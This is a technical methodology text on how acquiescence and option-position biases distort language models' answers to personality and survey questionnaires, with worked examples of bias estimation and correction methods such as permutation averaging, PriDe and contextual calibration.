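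The half-sum is easy to confuse with the difference. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up to an audit of language models as survey respondents, reports that the audit originally measured agreement as the forward mean minus the reverse mean. That difference rises when a respondent follows the content of the items, which is nearly the opposite of acquiescence. The original analysis also mistakenly compared the models' unreversed answers to 13 reverse-keyed items with human answers that were already reversed.

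### What the differences between respondents reveal

The same equations apply to a whole group. If three people have no bias and trait levels of 2, 3 and 4, their forward means are 2, 3 and 4 and their reverse means are 4, 3 and 2, so the correlation between the two is −1. If three people instead share a trait level of 3 but have biases of −1, 0 and +1, their forward and reverse means are both 2, 3 and 4, so the correlation is +1.

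Real groups differ in both respects. If trait and bias are independent of each other, the covariance of the two means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait:

Cov(*F*, *R*) = σ_*b*² − σ_*θ*².

A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in the bias. When there are enough items to make noise negligible, both means have the variance σ_*θ*² + σ_*b*², so the correlation is

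ρ = (σ_*b*² − σ_*θ*²) / (σ_*b*² + σ_*θ*²),

and the bias's share of the variance is (1 + ρ)/2. A correlation of zero corresponds to an even split.

Meyer and colleagues calculated these correlations for 56 instruction-tuned models and 20,993 people who had taken the same 300-item Big Five inventory. Forty-six of the models had open weights and 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were commercial: three Claude models, three GPT-5.4 models, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. The researchers presented each item in a new chat at temperature zero, which makes a model give its most probable output instead of drawing one at random. They counted each model as one respondent.

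| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models that varied their answers | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

People who agree more with statements like "I worry about things" tend to agree less with statements like "I keep my cool", whereas models that agree more with one kind tend to agree more with both. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two kinds is 0.68 for models and −0.82 for people, so the preference for one end of the scale accounts for (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% of the variance between models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% of the variance between people. Across the five traits, it accounts for 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. The percentages are calculated from the correlations,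 so they are not separate evidence.

The percentages also apply only to differences between respondents. Suppose developers have trained a group of assistants to be agreeable, and their trait levels have a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. If their biases have a standard deviation of 0.4, bias accounts for 0.16/0.17, or 94%, of the variance, even though the assistants are all agreeable. A large share therefore means that the test is poor at telling models apart, not necessarily that 81% to 90% of any one model's score is bias.

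Meyer and colleagues have further evidence against this reading, because their models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint on all five traits rather than near some other shared value. But their conclusion that the profiles are "not properties of the models themselves" is somewhat stronger than the correlations support. The bias is itself a fairly stable property of a model, at least within one questionnaire, and *Machine individuality* (2026) reports real differences between models in how they rate words.

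Some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence that the main cause is not sycophancy, a trained tendency to please the user, because sycophancy should make most models agree too much. However, the method cannot distinguish a trait from a wish to give the socially desirable answer, because that wish also moves *F* and *R* in opposite directions.

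### Larger and commercial models

Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the 46 open models, the correlation between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

The commercial models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and was in between on neuroticism.

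Meyer and colleagues nonetheless conclude that even the most capable models are outside the human range. They base this on a comparison with the average of people's answers. Averaging removes the random noise in each person's answers, but it also cancels real biases in opposite directions, so the average human looks less biased than a typical person is. Comparing the models with the median person is fairer to them in this respect, but it doesn't remove the noise. On either comparison, the commercial models are much closer to people than the open ones.

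### Why a biased test can look reliable

Researchers often judge a test by its internal consistency, which is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *n* items with an average correlation *r* between pairs of items, after the usual reverse scoring, it is

α = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A shared bias can raise alpha just as a shared trait can. In an invented ten-item test, two items with the same key correlate at 0.40. The table shows what happens if the trait causes this correlation and what happens if the bias does.

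| Cause of the correlation | All items forward-keyed | Half reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|
| Trait only | *r* = 0.40, α = 0.87 | *r* = 0.40, α = 0.87 |
| Bias only | *r* = 0.40, α = 0.87 | *r* = −0.04, α = −0.74 |

On the balanced test, 20 of the 45 pairs of items are keyed in the same direction and 25 in opposite directions. After reverse scoring, the bias produces a correlation of +0.40 in the same-direction pairs and −0.40 in the opposite-direction pairs, so the two nearly cancel. On the test with no reverse-keyed items, a trait can't be distinguished from a bias using the answers alone.

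Meyer and colleagues use "response orthogonality" for the share of items on which the trait and the bias lead to opposite answers. It is highest when half the items are reverse-keyed. They tested its effect on 29 instruments: the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed in a laboratory. Some instruments had no reverse-keyed items, and others were fully balanced.

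For the models, the correlation between an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items and its internal consistency (alpha) was −0.95. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. Alpha was −0.52 on one behavioural task. For people, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and internal consistency was −0.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on the one-sided instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones.

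An alpha of 0.9 from a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items is therefore no evidence that a model has the trait. Many published reliability figures for models need to be checked to see whether the questionnaire included such items.

### When the options are lotteries

In some of the 24 risk measures, the respondent chooses between two gambles instead of rating a statement, so the key depends on which option is the risky gamble. If the risky gamble is option B in one problem and option A in the next, someone who likes risk picks B and then A, while someone who prefers the letter B or the second position picks B both times. In these tasks, *b* measures selection bias, not agreement.

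People in the laboratory saw the lottery options in random order, but the models saw them in a fixed order with fixed labels. Models did no better on these tasks than on questionnaires, and their bias was larger on the risk instruments overall than on the personality scales. Replacing a questionnaire with a behavioural task does not remove the problem if the risky option usually has the same letter.

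The "decisions from description" task, in which respondents read the odds and payoffs of each gamble, is harder to interpret because the position of the risky option was correlated with whether the gamble involved gains or losses. Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. A model that did the same would appear to prefer one label.

### Checks on the result

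Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation, and language models handle negation badly, so a model might agree with "I do not worry" because it missed the "not". But when Meyer and colleagues dropped the personality inventory's negated reverse-keyed items, the forward-reverse correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08, so negation does not account for the pattern in the personality data. One of the risk questionnaires also has a negation in only one of its 30 items. Negation can still affect individual answers a great deal, which is a good reason to word reverse-keyed items carefully. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from a statement. Accuracy was 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid".

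The result could also depend on the prompt. Meyer and colleagues tested ten conditions, varying whether earlier items stayed in view, whether the answer came from generated text or token probabilities, and whether the scale ran forwards or backwards. The correlation between reverse-keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, and splitting the models by size hardly changed it. They ran the commercial models only in the standard condition, so these checks apply only to the open models.

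Reversing the scale shows that a bias of some kind remains, but it cannot establish that the models prefer agreement or disagreement as such. Finn, who always picks the first option, has a bias of +2 when agreement comes first and −2 when it comes last. A group of models with various position preferences would therefore produce the same inflated consistency in both orders, with the signs of their biases swapped.

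The five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items strengthen the correlations, but the table above shows that they do not cause them. With those models excluded, the bias still accounts for about 78% to 87% of the variance.

The small number of commercial models is a more serious limit. Meyer and colleagues describe the results for these ten models without testing the correlation separately. The correlation was positive and well outside the human range, though weaker than for the open models. With only ten models from a few companies, it depends heavily on which ones are in the sample.

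The use of temperature zero is the least tested of the possible problems. Suppose a model gives "moderately accurate" a probability of 0.45 on every item, "moderately inaccurate" 0.40 and "neither" 0.15. At temperature zero it always answers "moderately accurate", and its bias is +1. If it sampled its answers from these probabilities, its mean answer would be 3.05 and its bias only +0.05. Meyer and colleagues think it implausible that random sampling would change their results much, but they did not run the inventory that way. Temperature zero can also amplify a weak trait signal, so it is unclear how random sampling would change the bias's share of the variance.

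### Crossing the key with the order of the options

Meyer and colleagues' *b* includes any consistent preference for one end of the list, so Yara and Finn have the same *b* when agreement always comes first. A researcher can separate their two preferences by presenting every item twice, once with the agreeing end first and once with it last. The table illustrates this design, which is not a published procedure, with invented numbers. It gives the mean raw answers, where 5 always means "very accurate".

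| Items | Agreement listed first | Agreement listed last |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Reverse-keyed | 3.6 | 2.8 |

Each cell is the midpoint plus three effects. The trait adds to the top row and subtracts from the bottom one. The preference for the first option adds to the left column and subtracts from the right one. The scale-end preference adds to all four cells. This gives

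trait = (4.2 + 3.4 − 3.6 − 2.8)/4 = +0.3

scale-end preference = (4.2 + 3.4 + 3.6 + 2.8)/4 − 3 = +0.5

first-position preference = (4.2 + 3.6 − 3.4 − 2.8)/4 = +0.4.

Adding all three to 3 gives 4.2, which matches the top left cell. The left column repeats the earlier example, with means of 4.2 and 3.6. Its bias of 0.9 is the sum of a 0.5 preference for agreement and a 0.4 preference for the first option.

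Yara's cells would all be 5, which gives a scale-end preference of 2 and zero for the other two effects. Finn's would be 5 and 1 in both rows, which gives a first-position preference of 2 and zero for the other two. Ada, who always picks the letter A, would get the same result as Finn unless the researcher also changed which letter labels each position.

The table has four cells but only three effects, so it can also be used to check the method. Changing the order lowers the mean by 0.8 in both rows. If it lowered one row by 0.8 and the other by 0.1, the effects would not simply add together, and the three estimates would be unreliable. This can easily happen near the ends of the scale, because an answer that is already 5 cannot go higher.

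The design takes 600 prompts for a 300-item inventory. Meyer and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a variant that takes less work, in which the response scale is reversed on half the items and no reverse-keyed items are written. In the top row, the mean of 4.2 and 3.4 is 3.8, which is free of the position preference but still contains the trait and the preference for agreement. The variant would therefore work for a model like Finn but not for one like Yara.

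### Which way current models lean

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of acquiescence in people.

The broadest data on recent models come from Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They asked 37 models to answer a Lithuanian workplace survey as particular employees, described by age, job, education and other facts, and compared the answers with those of 263 real employees. Two of the survey's scales, about attitudes to change at work, include both positively and negatively keyed items. They used these items to calculate the half-sum and expressed each model's distance from the human average in human standard deviations.

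| Model | Agreement compared with people |
|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | +1.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.54 |

The 37 models averaged +0.24, and 29 of them agreed more than people did. All six Claude models agreed less. Zero is the human average, which may itself include some acquiescence, so a model with a negative score could still agree with most statements. When the researchers told six of the models to use the whole scale and not to be overly agreeable, the average for those six rose from +0.21 to +0.33.

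These differences are small compared with the biases in the personality study, and the two studies differ even more in how forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers correlate. On the same two scales, the correlation was negative in all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested, with a mean of −0.52, whereas Meyer and colleagues found positive correlations throughout. The results are compatible because the audit compared different simulated employees within one model. The employee descriptions make the trait vary a lot, while the model's own bias stays about the same from one employee to the next. When 56 models without assigned roles are compared, the biases can vary and there is little to make the models differ in trait.

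The audit therefore shows that current models can account for an item's direction when they are given a description of the kind of person answering. All 68 items were also in a single prompt, which may have helped the models stay consistent. The result does not imply that a model has a steady trait of its own without an assigned role.

The audit also found a preference for the middle of the scale, which the half-sum does not measure. On average, the models chose the middle 17 percentage points more often than people did and the extremes 22 points less often. A model that always answers "neither" has a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of zero, so it looks like an unbiased respondent with an average level of the trait. Researchers should report how often a model uses each point on the scale alongside the trait and bias estimates.

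### Models that lean towards "no"

Braun reports the reverse of acquiescence. He gave five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, questions about legal texts with two possible answers. In the neutral form, the model chose between two words, such as "valid" and "void". Other forms asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models answered "no" to the "agree" form more often than they had chosen the second word in the neutral form. Four of the five did the same with the "disagree" form. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in the question. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

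His published counts do not support this conclusion well. In the "disagree" form, "no" corresponds to the first word, so the "no" answers should be compared with the first-word choices. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first word 2,915 times out of 3,394, but answered "no" to the "disagree" form only 1,390 times.

The "agree" and "disagree" forms can also serve as a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. A respondent with no preference for "yes" or "no" says "yes" to exactly one of them, so the two shares of "yes" add up to 100%. The sums in this table use unrounded shares.

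| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o leans neither way. The neutral form may have skewed the comparison, because the word corresponding to "yes" always came first. A preference for the first option would make the models seem to turn against that answer when the options were removed. The models may also have misunderstood "Do you disagree", so the table is not strong evidence for a "yes" preference either.

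Hasan and colleagues provide better evidence that some models lean towards "no". They asked each question in a plain form and a negated form, which have opposite correct answers. They then subtracted each model's accuracy on questions where "no" was correct from its accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct. Fifteen of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" (a positive gap) and 14 towards "no" (a negative gap). The gap was +84 points for Qwen3-0.6B, which said "yes" to almost everything, and −66 points for the small Gemma 4 E2B. Among the commercial models, it was +10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, −25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −34 for GPT-5.4-mini.

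Opus 4.7's lean towards "no" came almost entirely from the negated questions. On the plain questions, it was right 89.2% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 87.0% when it was "no". GPT-5.4-mini leaned towards "no" even on the plain questions, getting 67.1% right when the answer was "yes" and 88.7% when it was "no". Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the models might lean less when they can reason before answering.

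A model's bias on one task poorly predicts its bias on another. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards "yes" on the logic questions but agreed 0.35 standard deviations less than people did in the workplace survey. GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite. The two studies use different zero points, but Meyer and colleagues also found that a model's bias was most stable within one questionnaire and less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Researchers therefore have to estimate a model's preference for one end of the scale from the same questionnaire that supplies the trait scores, which is impossible if that questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items.

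## Correcting the scores, and what is left afterwards

When a test shows a label or position preference, a researcher can try to remove it from the scores. The main methods require very different numbers of prompts, as this table shows for a 300-item inventory with five answer options.

| Correction | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Average over all 120 orders | 36,000 |
| Average over five rotations | 1,500 |
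| Average over both directions of the scale | 600 |
| PriDe, with 5% of items rotated | 360 |
| Contextual calibration, with three blank prompts | 303 |

Retraining the model is a separate kind of fix, with its own costs.

### Averaging over orders

Permutation averaging means asking the same question with the options in several orders and averaging the results for each option text:

averaged *p*(text) = (1/*m*) × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ)

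Here *m* is the number of orders, and each *p* is the probability of the label the text has in that order. The invented model below chooses among three options and is biased toward the letter A.

| Text at A | Text at B | Text at C | *p*(A) | *p*(B) | *p*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Neither | Inaccurate | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Neither | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
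| Neither | Inaccurate | Accurate | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

"Accurate" gets 0.500, 0.125 and 0.167, which average 0.26. "Neither" also averages 0.26, and "inaccurate" averages 0.47. The corrected answer is therefore "inaccurate", although the original list gave "accurate".

This correction requires the probability of each label. The most probable label is A in all three rows, so someone who recorded only the model's top choice would see each text chosen once and could not tell which one the model prefers. Because gpt-3.5-turbo did not provide probabilities, Zheng and colleagues drew 100 replies to each prompt and used the share giving each label as an estimate. At 100 replies per prompt, a 300-item inventory with five rotations would require 150,000 replies.

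Rotating the answers is the usual compromise, because each answer then appears once with every label. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used four rotated orders to test 18 instruction-tuned models on exam questions. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. Rotation cut the average spread of recall from 13.2 percentage points to 2.0 and raised accuracy by 7.9 points.

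Rotations do not cancel every effect of order, because neighbouring texts mostly stay together. For example, "very accurate" is directly above "moderately accurate" in four of the five rotations. Averaging over all orders avoids this. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, measure inconsistency as the variance of an option's probability across orders. Full averaging always brings this variance to zero, because every starting order leads to the same set of prompts, so a zero is no evidence that the answer is right. In their tests, averaging raised accuracy for every combination of model and dataset except Microsoft's Phi-2 on a set of science questions, where accuracy fell from 55.2% to 45.5%.

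Guda and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for averaging by processing the question once and reusing that work for every order of the options, which saved roughly 36% to 55% of the tokens. An item from the Machine Personality Inventory has about 30 tokens before the options and 30 in the options themselves, so five rotations would save (4 × 30)/(5 × 60), or 40%. This method works only if the researcher runs the model directly and the statement comes before the options.

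### Keeping the scale in order

A five-point scale can be ordered in 120 ways, but only the original order and its reverse keep the options in a natural sequence. Many researchers use only these two to avoid the odd lists that the others produce.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of models that imitate demographic groups, reversed the scale for half of the sampled answers. Before the two halves were combined, their means differed by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 0.8 of a point on a 1-to-5 scale. The paper suggests that the effect was so large partly because the base model, Phi-3-mini, is small.

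Averaging the scores from the two answer orders cancels a preference for the first line, because that line is the agreeing end of the scale in one order and the disagreeing end in the other. However, "neither" is the middle option, (C), in both orders, so averaging doesn't remove a preference for that letter or position, which then looks like neutrality.

Numbered scales have the same problem, because models tend to choose 3. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruction-tuned models asked for a random number from 1 to 5 gave 3 most often in 30 of 33 combinations of model and test condition. Reversing only the numbers' meanings, as Weeber and colleagues did, leaves 3 at the midpoint. Choosing a random number is a different task from giving a rating, so how strongly this preference affects ratings is unknown.

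Guda and colleagues tested a method that combines forward and reversed orders on exam questions. It lowered their measure of inconsistency by 36% on average, leaving most of it in place. For a Likert scale, a researcher can check the two natural orders by also running the rotations on a sample of items. If the answers are much the same, averaging the two orders is probably good enough.

Neither kind of averaging removes a preference for the words "very accurate", because each probability is credited to the answer's text, wherever it appears. The four base models that answered "very accurate" to all 989 items when the options had no letters would get exactly the same trait scores after averaging over every order.

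### Estimating the label preference from a few items

PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", is a cheaper method from Zheng and colleagues. They assume that the probability of a label is proportional to a fixed preference for that label, multiplied by the model's belief about the text beside it:

*p*(label) ∝ prior(label) × belief(text at that label).

The prior includes both letter bias and position bias, because the letters stay in alphabetical order and each one always labels the same line. To estimate the prior, the researcher rotates the option texts on a few items and takes the geometric mean of each label's probability across the rotations. A full set of rotations pairs every label with every text once, so the model's beliefs about the texts contribute the same factor to each label. Any remaining difference between labels comes from the prior.

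In the example above, label A has probabilities of 0.500, 0.750 and 0.500, whose geometric mean is 0.572. B and C each have a geometric mean of 0.191. Dividing each mean by the total of all three gives priors of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The researcher then divides the probabilities in the original answer by these priors and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Text in the original list | Observed | Prior | Observed / prior | Corrected |
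|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Accurate | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| (B) Neither | 0.167 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| (C) Inaccurate | 0.333 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.50 |

These are exactly the beliefs used to invent the numbers, which fit PriDe's assumption perfectly. Averaging gave 0.47 for "inaccurate", which is slightly flatter. Zheng and colleagues also found that averaging noticeably flattens real models' answers and changes even confident ones, while PriDe rarely changes confident answers.

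PriDe saves computation by using one prior for the whole test. On a 300-item inventory, the researcher rotates the options in 15 items, averages the 15 priors and applies the result to the other 285 items, which need one prompt each. On CommonsenseQA, this took 20% more computation than the uncorrected test and cut the average spread of recall from 13.2 to 6.3 points. That is a reduction of about half, compared with 85% for rotating every item, which took five times the original computation. PriDe increased the spread for some models, including llama-2-70B on MMLU, where it rose from 4.1 to 5.7 points.

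Guda and colleagues report a more serious failure of PriDe in three models of about 3 billion parameters. PriDe lowered the spread of recall by 24% on average, but nearly tripled the variance of an option's probability when the options were reordered. If a fixed prior explained the bias, dividing out that prior should have made the answers more consistent.

That comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The variance can rise because the corrected probabilities are more extreme, even if the chosen answers change no more often. With PriDe, Phi-2's variance rose from 0.030 to 0.130 on a set of telecommunications questions, while the share of its answers that changed when the options were reversed fell from 81% to 75%, so the model was still inconsistent.

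PriDe's assumption that the model's belief stays the same in every order is even harder to defend for a Likert scale, because four of the five rotations break the scale's sequence. A prior estimated from those reordered lists may not describe the model's behaviour on the usual order. Estimating probabilities from sampled replies adds another problem. If (E) never appears in 100 replies, its estimated probability and its prior are both zero, and the researcher can't divide by the prior without adding a small constant.

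Zheng and colleagues found that priors transferred reasonably well between exam subjects, but they recommend estimating them again when the subject changes a lot. For a personality test, the safest choice is to estimate them by rotating items from that test.

### Dividing by the answer to a blank prompt

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, divides by the probabilities from a content-free prompt, as Song and colleagues later did in their personality study. With *p* for an option's probability on the real item and *c* for its probability on the blank one, the full formula is

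corrected *p*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ) / (*p*₁/*c*₁ + *p*₂/*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ/*c*ₙ).

GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2% when the review was "N/A". Suppose it then gives a real review 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative". Dividing each probability by its "N/A" value gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". Dividing both results by their sum makes them add up to 1 without affecting which option wins, and gives "Positive" a corrected probability of 43%.

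Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's scores on three content-free inputs: "N/A", a placeholder token and an empty string. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, with no solved examples in the prompt, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. Accuracy rose less on many other tasks and occasionally fell.

Accuracy depended on the input used for the correction. On film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with the input "the" and 79.4% with "the man." On news articles, "the man." gave only 62.0%, while an empty string gave 64.7%. A self-assessment test has no accuracy figures to guide the choice of input.

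An input can also have content the researcher did not intend. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. If both sentences are "N/A", the model leans towards saying the second follows from the first, because they match. Dividing the model's scores on real questions by its scores on this input then adds a bias.

On a Likert scale, the method also counts a sensible answer of "neither" to a blank statement as bias. This invented model answers "neither" in both cases.

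| Option | Blank | With statement | Ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Inaccurate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The correction turns a fairly clear neutral answer into weak agreement. One could reduce this problem by leaving "neither" out of the blank comparison and correcting only the balance between agreement and disagreement, though nobody seems to have tested this on a personality questionnaire.

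Unlike the methods based on order, contextual calibration also reduces any preference for the phrase "very accurate". The blank prompt still contains the option texts, so the probabilities it produces include that preference, and dividing by them reduces it. But calibration may leave an order effect, as it did for Song and colleagues' base models. A researcher could calibrate each order with its own blank prompt and then average the results, which would take a few extra prompts per order.

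### Training the preference away

Several groups have tried to change the model so that a single prompt gives a stable answer. Guda and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their training objective penalises changes in an option's probability when the options are reordered. It needs no correct answers, so it seems suitable for questionnaires.

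A model can avoid that penalty by always giving every option the same probability. Guda and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards confident answers. Across their three models and four exam datasets, they report that the variance measure fell by about 58% on average and that the share of answers that changed on reversal fell by 52%.

Their published figures for Phi-2 are hard to reconcile. When they trained and tested it on the same science questions, the share of changed answers fell only from 63.3% to 62.3%, but they report an average fall of 76% when they trained it on those questions and tested it on other datasets. Larger models also remain untested.

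The objective has a deeper flaw for a self-assessment test, because a model could satisfy it perfectly by answering "very accurate" to every statement, with full confidence and in every order. On an exam, falling accuracy would reveal the problem. A questionnaire has no correct answers, so the training could replace a preference for a letter with a preference for a phrase, and the model would still pass the order checks.

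Guda and colleagues also tested Bias Node Pruning, a 2024 method that deletes the final-layer weights interacting most with an estimated direction of bias. It lowered the variance measure by 12% and the share of changed answers by 14%, much smaller reductions than they report for LoRA.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, used reinforcement learning on models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's mean. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time the options are in a certain order, all the answers in that group score the same as the mean, so the model gets no signal to change.

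The new version groups the answers to a four-option question asked in five option orders (the four rotations and the reverse). Each answer gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if not. It also gets a consistency reward of +1 if it matches the group's single most common text and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the model gives one answer for each order, the two rewards have equal weight, and four of the five answers are correct. Leaving out small adjustments for length and format, the scores are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Their mean is 1.2 and their standard deviation is 1.6, so each correct answer gets an advantage of (2 − 1.2)/1.6 = 0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. Training therefore strongly discourages the answer that depended on order. The paper reports less selection bias than earlier methods on seven benchmarks, while accuracy remains high.

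The statement "You feel comfortable around people" has no correct answer to reward. If only the consistency reward remained, a model could earn all of it by always choosing "neither". A researcher could instead train the model on exam questions and hope that it also learns to ignore answer order when describing itself, but none of these experiments tested that.

Training a model to correct its response bias also changes the model being tested, so the corrected score describes the fine-tuned model. To attribute that score to the original model, the researcher would need evidence that the training changed only the response bias.

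### When the bias goes and little remains

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran the largest test of what remains after averaging. They gave 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks people about things like their sex, health insurance and employment. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

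They read the probabilities of the option letters and measured how evenly each model spread its answers, using normalised entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*, where *k* is the number of options.

An even split gives 1 and a certain answer gives 0. With two options, a 90–10 split gives 0.47.

The entropy of people's answers varies greatly from question to question. Census answers are split almost evenly on sex, but most are "no" on whether the person gave birth in the past 12 months. With the options in their original order, each base model had a similar entropy on both questions. Larger models spread their answers more evenly than smaller ones, whatever the question.

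The researchers then averaged over all orders of the options, using at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six answers and at most 50 for OpenAI's models. The base models' entropy was then about 1 on every question, whatever the model's size. Most of the earlier differences between these models had come from label and position preferences.

Instruction-tuned models gave less even answers, and the entropy of their answers varied more from question to question, but the answers were not generally closer to the census. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. Averaged over the questions, every model's corrected answers were closer to an even split than to the census data for the whole country or any state.

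The largest instruction-tuned models are a partial exception. Instruction tuning clearly moved answers towards the census only in models above about 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Its figures are less exact because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens, and the researchers had to estimate the rest. They did not test models newer than the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation.

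Eight other prompts, including one that told the model to answer as if it lived in a US household, gave similar results in the open models. Letting models fill in the whole survey, with their earlier answers in view, did not make them resemble the population either. A classifier could tell the resulting records from real ones more than 90% of the time.

### Why flat answers seem to represent someone

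Researchers often ask which social group a model's answers resemble most. If the answers are nearly even, the result depends on the groups. Suppose a model splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, group X splits 55–45 and group Y splits 90–10. The divergence is

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/*q*) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/(1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the share of the group that answers "yes". This comes to 0.005 for X and 0.51 for Y. The model appears to represent X far better, although its answer contains no information about either group.

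Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in two collections of opinion surveys, with about 1,500 and 2,300 questions. The more evenly a group's answers were spread across the options, the more "aligned" with that group the models appeared. The researchers use this to reinterpret a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found base models closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Those groups had the most evenly spread answers on the same surveys. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, had the least evenly spread answers.

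Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models did not fit the pattern on the US opinion surveys before averaging. These three models also had the most pre-training compute. So the explanation does not cover the uncorrected results of every large tuned model, and a model's resemblance to one group could sometimes reflect more than evenness.

### A flat answer has several possible causes

Removing the bias from a model's scores is easier than working out its opinion from what is left. If averaging leaves an even split, the model may have been indifferent, it may not have known enough to answer, or the method of reading its answer may have failed.

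Comparing the entropy within each order to the entropy after averaging helps show why an averaged answer is flat. A model that spreads its probability evenly in every order has an entropy of 1 before and after averaging. Ada, who always picks the letter A, has an entropy of 0 in every order and 1 after averaging, because each text appears equally often under A. Both patterns occurred in the census study. The smaller base models tended to put most of their probability on one letter, while the larger ones were often close to an even split before any correction. Researchers should therefore publish the average entropy within each order next to the entropy of the averaged answer.

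The researcher can't infer Ada's opinions from her result. She might have a view that doesn't show in the output. For example, if her symbol binding is weak, meaning she doesn't reliably match answers to their letters, a preference for one letter could override the answer she would choose. The researcher may be able to find that view by reading the written reply instead of the first token, or by asking for an open response.

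When the answers are flat in every order, adding context can help to show whether the model lacks information or has no preference. A model asked the sex of an unnamed person, for example, lacks the facts to answer. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's workplace survey, models followed the direction of the items once they had a description of an employee. If a model does the same on a personality test but gives flat answers without a description, it can evidently understand the items, and it becomes more plausible that the answers are flat because the model has no strong self-description.

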